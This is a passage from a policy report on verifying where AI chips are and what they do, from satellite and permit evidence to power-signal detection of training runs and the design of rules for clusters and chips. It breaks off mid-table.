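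Thermal satellites, which photograph heat, could make this judgment easier. The British company SatVu launched one on March 30, 2026, with pixels of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu tells investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that a site's heat can reveal the start of operations days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu sells the images, so independent tests would be more convincing. The company told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of satellites could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day.

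Heat alone does not distinguish an AI data center from other large computing sites. One of SatVu's published images shows a Bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a mine in that town uses 700 megawatts, enough for one of the largest AI sites.

### Data centers with their own power plants

Some developers avoid the long wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, known as "behind-the-meter" power. The energy data company Cleanview reports in *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* that developers built four such data centers in 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts. It expects the total to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

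Data centers that generate their own power can be missing from the utility records an investigator would normally request. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on its own turbines since September 2025, because the utility could not connect it for years. The utility's electricity sales figures would not include that consumption. The gap may be temporary, since Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually, and Epoch AI finds that nearly all large sites do.

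In the United States, a private power plant also provides new evidence of a data center. Gas turbines need air quality permits and a fuel supply, and their tall exhaust stacks show up in images. Cleanview traced these projects through hundreds of permits and other filings. Its satellite images show nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two Memphis-area sites, with a combined capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. Neighbors are also likely to notice the turbines, which residents near the Vantage site compare to jet engines.

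The permits for a data center's power supply may be in a different state from the data center itself. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that xAI put the turbines for its Memphis site just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. An investigator who checked only Tennessee's records would have found the huge data center but missed its main source of power.

Announcements of power plants don't reliably show which plants are being built. The developer Fermi America describes its Project Matador as under construction, but Cleanview's images show no noticeable work for months, because the company has no tenant and cannot raise the money. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius is struggling to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant that it needs to supply Microsoft with computing power.

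### Coverage and blind spots

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) covered 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's coverage had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44% of chips. The current list has 96 sites, and Epoch AI puts their combined facility power at 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

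The latest coverage figure of 46% has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI estimates the total number of AI chips in the world from chip sales. The figure is a share of computing capacity, not of data centers. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity may therefore be at ordinary sites that its analysts have not yet studied.

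Other sites are missing because the method works poorly on them. Data centers below 100 megawatts attract less news coverage, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one of these data centers can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat. Meta's Prometheus has its chips spread among weatherproof tents, rented space and conventional buildings, so the analysts had to combine images with land use maps and turbine permits.

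Many places do not publish permits online, which makes it hard to predict how far a site will grow. Finding a site also does not reveal who uses it, because cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Even for a site that Google owns, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". A regulator with legal powers could demand this information from the owner, but a foreign government could not.

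### Observing China

Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn about a site in China. Epoch AI counted and measured its cooling towers and estimated that the four AI buildings could support 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on the study, adds that Epoch AI checked this estimate against figures for the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). The three figures are about as close to each other as the six for Abilene.

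The estimate also relied on information that satellites cannot provide. About 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by that figure. For 286 megawatts of capacity, this gives 217 megawatts, close to the 216 that Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens. If Huawei has filled all its racks, the true figure is about a third higher. The expected opening date of December 2026 is based on a local government notice that the building had passed its completion filing.

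Huawei publicly announced the Horinger project, an official ceremony marked the start of construction, and the local government publishes updates. The study therefore shows that outsiders can measure a Chinese site whose location they already know, but it does not show that they could find one the government wanted to hide.

Even when a site is known, it can be unclear who owns its chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt data center whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Only three of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's September list were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, attributes the low number to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of Chinese data centers.

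ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a sense of how much is missing. Two researchers separately estimated China's total computing capacity, one by counting chips and the other from the needs of Chinese AI models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely, but they were confident only that the true figure was within a factor of ten. Horinger, Ulanqab and a third site described in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* together have about 236,000 H100-equivalents, around 8% of the estimated total.

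### Heim and Pilz's doubts

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their main objection was that analysts could not easily tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power they use. The Federation agrees that satellite images do not show chips, but says they are still valuable for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for roughly estimating a site's capacity.

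Epoch AI's later results answer the objection about power fairly well. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is precise enough for many purposes, though Epoch AI often needed permits and company statements to get that close.

Heim and Pilz's point about chips still holds. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened, then divides the site's power by the power each chip needs. If it guesses the wrong chip, its estimate of computing capacity can be off by a factor of two even when the power figure is exact. Sales records are therefore as important as images for estimating a site's computing capacity, though images are more useful for finding out where the chips went.

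### Whether a government could hide a site

Epoch AI argues that a modern AI project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. A gigawatt site needs enormous cooling equipment, and thousands of people from many companies help to build it. About 3,000 people were working at the Abilene site in July 2025. The argument is a good one for commercial sites, but a government willing to pay for concealment would build its sites differently.

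Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how the chance of detection changes with size. They relied on a test of image-recognition software by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain the difference by the equipment outside:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside |
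|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10-megawatt limit is far below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes thin. Based on the H100 figures, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days needs 28 megawatts of IT power, so software like Clymer's might recognize a site that Epoch AI would miss. But Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single test is weak evidence. Recognizing a data center in a chosen image is also easier than searching a country, where even a low rate of false alarms would leave thousands of buildings to check.

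Electricity records narrow the search, but they leave many candidates. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power day and night, as do 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Investigators may also lack access to electricity records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that one country might have to get another's grid data through espionage.

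These figures all assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger one difficult to hide. Such a site would leave a serious gap in any agreement to limit training, because 97,500 H100s could perform the estimated computation for Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

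Such a site would need about 130 megawatts for its servers. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could use such reactors to power the site without a grid connection, a gas pipeline or a permit. The site would still have to get rid of the heat. An operator could release warm water into a river or the sea instead of using cooling towers, but a thermal satellite might detect it.

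A gigawatt site would need several such reactors and about 700,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten use the supply of chips to set a rough upper limit on the size of a secret site. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would need roughly 1.5 gigawatts of IT power, so this limit does not rule out a secret gigawatt site. But a government would have to collect most of the missing chips in one place without a supplier, smuggler or construction worker revealing it.

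People may be the best source of evidence about a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and think governments could use them within a year. They warn that some ways of detecting underground construction could not distinguish a data center from other buried structures. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that suppliers of specialized data center components could reveal where they delivered them. They propose using images and supplier records to choose sites for inspection, as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan its inspections of nuclear facilities.

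A gigawatt site would be very hard to hide completely, so a government might find it easier to disguise its purpose by calling it a cryptocurrency mine or a commercial cloud data center. It could also divide the chips among forty 25-megawatt sites. Satellites would probably find most of those buildings, but inspectors would still have to work out which ones were training the same model.

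## Telling whether a facility is training a model

A fast power meter could probably show whether most of a data center's chips are working together on one training run. The chips in such a run wait for one another at every step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm that ordinary inference lacks. For a whole building, the evidence for this still comes from simulations. Researchers have tested sensors closer to the chip on real hardware, with an accuracy of 97 to 98%, but a regulator would have to either install them inside the servers or trust readings from the operator's own equipment.

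### Why total power is not enough

An analyst who has found a 100-megawatt site still does not know whether it is training one model, answering users' questions, running hundreds of small experiments, or doing all of these for several tenants.

Total power does not even reveal how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, started from this relation:

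Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter measures only power. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A few operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore draw as much power as many that each use little.

The researchers measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared work could go unnoticed. The upper bound was 116% of the chips' capacity in the declared number format. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This bound assumes that every uncertainty favors the operator at once, but one specific schedule the researchers worked out would still hide at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%.

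### The rhythm of training

Second-to-second changes in power are more informative. In each training step, the chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses published measurements to model this cycle as repeating about once a second, with calculation taking up 55 to 80% of it and power falling by about 30% during the exchange. If the chips in a run draw 100 megawatts at their peak, the site's demand swings by about 30 megawatts every second.

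Inference also makes power draw fluctuate, but irregularly. Requests arrive at random and need different amounts of work, and the software adds and removes them at every step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also says that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronized servers, which would make its power swings smaller.

Grid engineers already treat the swings in power demand from training as a problem. "Forced Oscillations" puts them at tens of megawatts, repeating every 1 to 20 seconds, and *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) says that a single job can cause swings of hundreds of megawatts. Ko and Zhu warn that these swings could set off oscillations across a wide area of the grid. Sudden steps in demand can also make generator shafts vibrate dangerously, according to *Active Filter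 Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that an official responsible for grid reliability in Texas has compared AI data centers to steel mills.

### A detector that follows the rhythm

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on a simulated data center. One large job has 90% of the computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, share the rest. The large job is a training run in half of the simulated records and inference in the other half. The detector has to identify which it is, using five minutes of readings from a single meter.

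The rhythm of training steps drifts, which makes training harder to detect. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip or congested link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day also shift the speed by 1 to 2%. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% when it typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second and 23% when it drifted by 0.4.

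The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research, called Viterbi tracking, that can follow a moving frequency:

1. Cut the five-minute record into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds.
2. In each segment, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical level in that segment.
3. Choose one frequency per segment so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.
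4. Report training if the score is above a threshold that only 1% of the records without a large training run exceed.

The score is:

Score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of segments

The penalty keeps the path from jumping to whichever random fluctuation is strongest in each segment, so only a strong frequency that changes slowly gets a high score.

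At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second. The tracker missed some disguised runs in many five-minute windows, but over a full day it detected at least 87% of runs under even the most effective disguise, which also made training much more expensive.

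The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast changes before it takes a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies. Hourly utility records cannot show the rhythm, so a regulator would have to install a meter or get fast readings from the operator.

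### Doubts about the simulation

Nobody has yet tried the tracker on a real data center. Ko and Zhu could not check their model of training against measurements from whole facilities, because companies keep those private. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of inference and have not compared it with real data either. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the inference model. For example, a company that runs a large batch of test questions through an AI model may produce a regular cycle too, and a site that does this often would trigger the detector in more than 1% of windows.

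Other periodic loads cause the same confusion. The researchers simulated five loads that do not train a model, including a repeating non-AI calculation, regular bursts of inference and the cycling of a chip's power controller. They gave these to three classifiers that used more features of the power record than the tracker does. All three labeled each load as training at least 97% of the time. A regulator could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but would need access to the site to make one.

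Large runs may also have a slower rhythm than the simulated one. The tracker looks for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but each step of a 100-day DeepSeek-V3 run would last about 37 seconds. There might still be faster swings within a step, but a regulator would be wise to search for slower rhythms too, which requires longer segments. Developers also have a financial reason to shorten the pauses that create the signal, because idle chips do no useful work.

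Equipment that protects the grid could unintentionally hide the rhythm of training. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that smooths demand with filters and batteries. When a rack's power suddenly drops by 80%, the demand on the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid-connection requirements that would limit oscillating demand, so such equipment may become common. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, however, one meter for the building is not enough.

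### Why one alarm proves little

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day has 288 five-minute windows:

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms per day

The chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 94%. If a regulator put such a meter at each of the 96 sites on Epoch AI's list and no site was training a large model, the meters would still produce about 280 alarms a day.

An undisguised training run would set off the detector in more than 270 of the day's 288 windows, so a regulator can distinguish a site with a large training run from one without by counting alarms. Suppose the regulator investigates only when a site has ten or more alarms in one day. If false alarms occur independently, a site without a large training run would reach that threshold on fewer than one day in a thousand. A run that set off the detector in only a tenth of the windows would average 29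 alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible test that can raise an alarm before the end of the day. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. If a share *p* of the simulated windows scored at least as high, the window's evidence value is 1 ÷ (2√*p*). A window with a median score has a value of 0.7, and one that just reaches the top 1% has a value of 5. The test multiplies the values as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

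A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a value of about 35. If the first two windows both scored this high, the product of their values would be above 1,000, so the test could catch an obvious run in ten minutes. A fainter signal takes longer to detect. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

Both methods can fail if the false alarms have a common cause. For example, a batch job with a training-like rhythm could run all night and trigger the detector in every window. More hours of readings would then only make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer, so ruling out a common cause requires a different kind of evidence.

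### Measuring closer to the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's parameters, probably because memory speed limits that part of the training step.

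In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used software that collected nine measurements Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the software separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the time windows without training. On GPU models missing from the software's own training data, its accuracy was above 99% for undisguised work.

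The three approaches make different demands on the regulator and the operator:

| | Facility power meter | Current probe | Chip telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulated data center | One H200 GPU | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time |
| Result without disguise | At least 96% of runs detected, 1% false alarms | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms (disguised runs included) |
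| Access | Power cable for the building or rack | Inside each monitored server | Software on each monitored machine |
| Trust | Regulator owns the meter | Regulator owns the probe | Operator's chips supply the readings |
| Privacy | Shows only power | Fast readings might expose details of a model | Shows no parameters, data or code |

The difference of one percentage point in accuracy does not make telemetry the better choice, because the studies used different workloads, and Gargiulo and Kulp sorted recordings into three categories while Rahman and Tajdari used two. Whether the readings can be trusted matters more. An operator that controls the machine could replace the telemetry with false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs protected counters, signed data and monitoring software that the operator cannot alter. The method may suit a cloud company that wants to check its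 customers, because a customer does not control the underlying machine.

A probe avoids this problem but is more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need continuous on-site monitoring, and they cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters. Their own detector performed almost as well with 1/256 as many readings per second, so a regulator could use a slower probe that would probably reveal less.

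Errors also add up when a regulator monitors every chip. If 100,000 GPUs were serving users, a 3.06% error rate would produce about 3,000 false flags at any moment. If all of them were training one model, the software would flag nearly 99,000. The share of flagged chips is therefore more useful than any single flag, as long as the software doesn't make the same error on every chip running the same program.

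Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing what its operator has declared. In November 2026, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* described a detector fitted only to recordings of an H200's current while the chip was idle or performing declared inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, although none of those recordings included training. To reduce false alarms, it raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows were flagged.

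The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, which produced no false alarms, but the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation rather than a finding of guilt. The method depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work. When he left one kind of inference out of the recordings, the detector flagged all inference of that kind, and recordings from a single day matched other days poorly. Inspectors would have to watch the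 operator make the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training.

### Several sites and reinforcement learning

None of these studies measured a run spread over several data centers. If the sites combine gradients after every step, their chips should pause at about the same times, so meters at each site should record the same rhythm. A regulator could compare the records to find which sites are training the same model. This would help if a government had divided its chips among dozens of small sites.

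The comparison would be less useful if the developer used a method like DiLoCo. Each site would still have its own rhythm, but sites that synchronize only occasionally need not stay in step. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, even groups of chips in one building can run at their own pace. Eight equal groups in step produce a swing eight times as large as one group's, but if their timing is random, the combined swing is typically less than three times as large. The closest test is a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues of a run with very irregular timing. One classifier detected the run every time, and the other two detected it in 47% and 59% of records.

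Reinforcement learning poses a different difficulty because most of the computing can go into generating attempts at problems, which is inference and should look like inference on a meter. If a developer generated the attempts in one building and updated the model in another, the first building might resemble a site that serves users. If both jobs share a building, the meter may still detect the rhythmic power use of the chips that update the model, but this signal would be a smaller part of the total, and researchers have not yet measured it.

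An observer also can't infer much about the size or purpose of a run from a detected rhythm, which could come from a short experiment or from the final training of a frontier model. If the rhythm continues for three months, final training is more likely, but the run may be over by then.

### Inspections, records and people

Baker and colleagues consider the classification of workloads only a supplement to stronger checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they argue that it is too coarse to show that an operator has followed a rule about particular kinds of training or use. They ask operators to declare what their large clusters are doing, and propose six largely separate ways to test whether the declarations are true and complete:

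| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors | Readings to compare with the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
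| Whistleblower programs | Confidential reports from staff | Staff may be loyal or know too little |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information gathered without the operator's help | Other countries cannot easily check it |

If a meter repeatedly raises alarms at a site whose owner says it only serves users, inspectors could pick a random sample of the requests the owner claims to have processed, rerun them on trusted chips and compare the answers. For a declared training run, they could take two copies of the model saved at different times and repeat the training between them. They would then add up the computing needed for the declared work and check whether a large amount of the site's computing was unaccounted for. Developers could keep their models secret during these checks if the trusted chips were in a room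 that both sides controlled and only the result left the room.

Auditors can also use simpler records to check whether a company's income and spending fit the work it claims to do. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious, for example, of an AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A claim that a site is mining cryptocurrency is especially easy to test, because anyone can verify the results of mining quickly and with near certainty. Inspectors on site would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, which could supply power that the meters don't record.

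People who work on a model know things that sensors can't measure. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If a known site trained a model without declaring it, the likely witnesses would include the researchers, the managers who ordered the training and the staff who run the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees visit the inspectors' office regularly, so that a visit does not identify a whistleblower. During these visits, employees could check the company's declarations against what they know.

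Such programs need no new technology, while the technical layers need much more development and testing. The six layers are not fully independent. A government that limited a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and much of its rivals' intelligence work at the same time. If AI could do more of the engineering, that group would be smaller. Sensors are most valuable against such a project because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

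If the evidence is still ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly burdensome steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in a limited area, and a temporary pause of the cluster. A regulator can require these steps only if a law or treaty already obliges the operator to cooperate.

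## Attaching rules to large clusters

Inspectors can enter a data center or demand its records only if a law or treaty gives them that power. Its drafters must decide whether the rule applies to the training run, the cluster, the chips, the links between the chips or the power supply. The European Union and California already regulate developers by the size of their training runs. The US order that required reports on large clusters lasted only fifteen months. Limits on the links exist only as prototypes, and governments have so far regulated the power supply mainly to address electricity bills, pollution and grid reliability.

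| Target | Who must comply | How the government checks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model's developer | The developer's own figures and documents | Fines |
| Cluster | The owner of the chips | Reports, satellite images, inspections | Penalties for not reporting |
| Chips | Manufacturers, sellers and buyers | Sales records and export licenses | A blocked sale or, with new hardware, a disabled chip |
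| Links | Chip makers or data center operators | Network counters or tamper-resistant hardware | Large training runs become too slow |
| Power supply | The company that builds or runs the site | Permit and grid applications | No permit, no connection or a power cut |

### Training runs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of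 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from these larger developers for each violation.

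Neither law requires permission to start a training run. Both apply to the developer, so splitting the chips among several sites does not avoid them. However, the amount of compute a developer reports is hard to check. A run near the EU threshold needs so little power that electricity records would not expose a developer who reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after using 1.1 × 10²⁵. The evidence would have to come from the company's records or its employees, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers.

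A single threshold also treats all models alike. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

### Clusters

The order also covered hardware. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

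- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- It had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

On H100s at 8-bit precision, the speed condition works out as follows:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips

50,500 × 1.275 kilowatts × 1.14 ≈ 73 megawatts of IT power

The order did not specify a number format or mention sparsity. At 16 bits the same limit is about 101,000 chips and 147 megawatts. With the sparsity figure from Nvidia's data sheet, it is about 25,000 chips and 37 megawatts. An owner could therefore have disputed whether the limit was about 25,000 chips or four times that many.

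The Commerce Department proposed a more precise definition in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal counted operations "without sparsity" but still did not name a number format. It also raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the words about co-location.

Under the 2023 definition, a company with 40,000 H100s in each of two data centers had nothing to report, even if it used them all for one training run. The definition proposed in 2024 might have counted the two sites as a single cluster if the link between them was fast enough. But the proposal did not say whether a cable between cities counted as "data center networking". It also would not have covered sites joined by slow connections, such as the links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second that Google used to train a model across four regions.

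The order's reporting limits for clusters and for training runs did not match. At 30% utilization, a cluster at the reporting limit could complete 10²⁶ operations in 39 days. A developer willing to take 100 days would need 19,500 H100s, which together have 39% of the reportable speed. The developer would have had to report the training run, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the hardware.

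Under the proposal, companies would have notified the government every quarter of any reportable run or cluster planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions about security, ownership of the model and safety tests, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

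The penalties were small for companies of this size. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* puts the maximum penalty for failing to comply at a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The chips in a reportable cluster would have cost more than $1.5 billion at 2025 prices. The order also gave the government no power to stop a training run. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defense. A new president could revoke the order with a signature, and President Trump did so four months after the department published its proposal.

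### A limit of 16 chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods.

The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no approval.

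Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between their servers exceeded 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they worked together on a task over any network. The last condition closes a gap in the US order, which covered only clusters of co-located chips. It would cover the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B over the internet. Most of them would have had to register even without that condition, because they each ran eight B200s, which are equivalent to about 18 H100s.

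Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. An owner below the limit could therefore do little alone. Few individuals would exceed the limit by accident, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A cluster of this size is invisible to the methods that find large data centers:

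16 × 1.275 kilowatts × 1.14 ≈ 23 kilowatts

That is about as much as two ordinary data center racks. Even a training run at the size the treaty bans would need only about 195 H100s and 0.3 megawatts for 100 days. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for finding another country's clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but of no use at 1,000 or fewer. They rate supply chain tracking as very useful even for clusters as small as 16.

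They expect governments to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. The smallest would take two years. The two-year estimate conflicts with the draft treaty, which gives countries 120 days to locate, register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. If the estimate is right, most countries would unintentionally break the treaty in its first year.

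### Chips

To enforce such a limit, governments would have to know where almost every AI chip is. Scher and colleagues propose starting by comparing several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors with what owners declare. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had watched someone destroy it.

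Owners of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do today. They would still own the chips, and governments could offer cheap electricity or buy the chips from them. If inspectors could not tell whether a facility was obeying the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off. Countries that broke the treaty would face sanctions, and as a last resort other countries would act to disrupt their projects.

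The chips already on the black market are a serious problem for this plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16. Governments would not find these chips by tracking new production, so they would depend on informants, undercover purchases and rewards for handing chips in.

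Existing US export controls also apply to chips, but they depend on who the buyer is because the seller cannot control what happens to the chips after the sale. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a digital license that a regulator would renew periodically. If the license expired, the chip would slow down or stop. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar system, along with chips whose location could be verified. Location checks could let a company sell to a country with a smuggling problem, because the seller could find out if the chips had left.

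Both ideas require chips that resist tampering by skilled engineers who may have a government's help. They would do little about chips already in use. Manufacturers could add some tracking to those chips through software updates, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline the update. And a hacker who gained control of a remote off switch could shut down computers that hospitals or banks rely on.

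### The links between chips

A government could restrict how many chips can work together instead of restricting who gets them. Chips in an approved group, known as a "fixed set", would exchange data at full speed, while anything sent outside the group would go through a slow connection. Copies of a finished model can serve users independently, but copies in training have to exchange gradients, so a low enough limit would obstruct large training runs without affecting inference.

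Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. They measured the traffic between the servers during different tasks:

| Task | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
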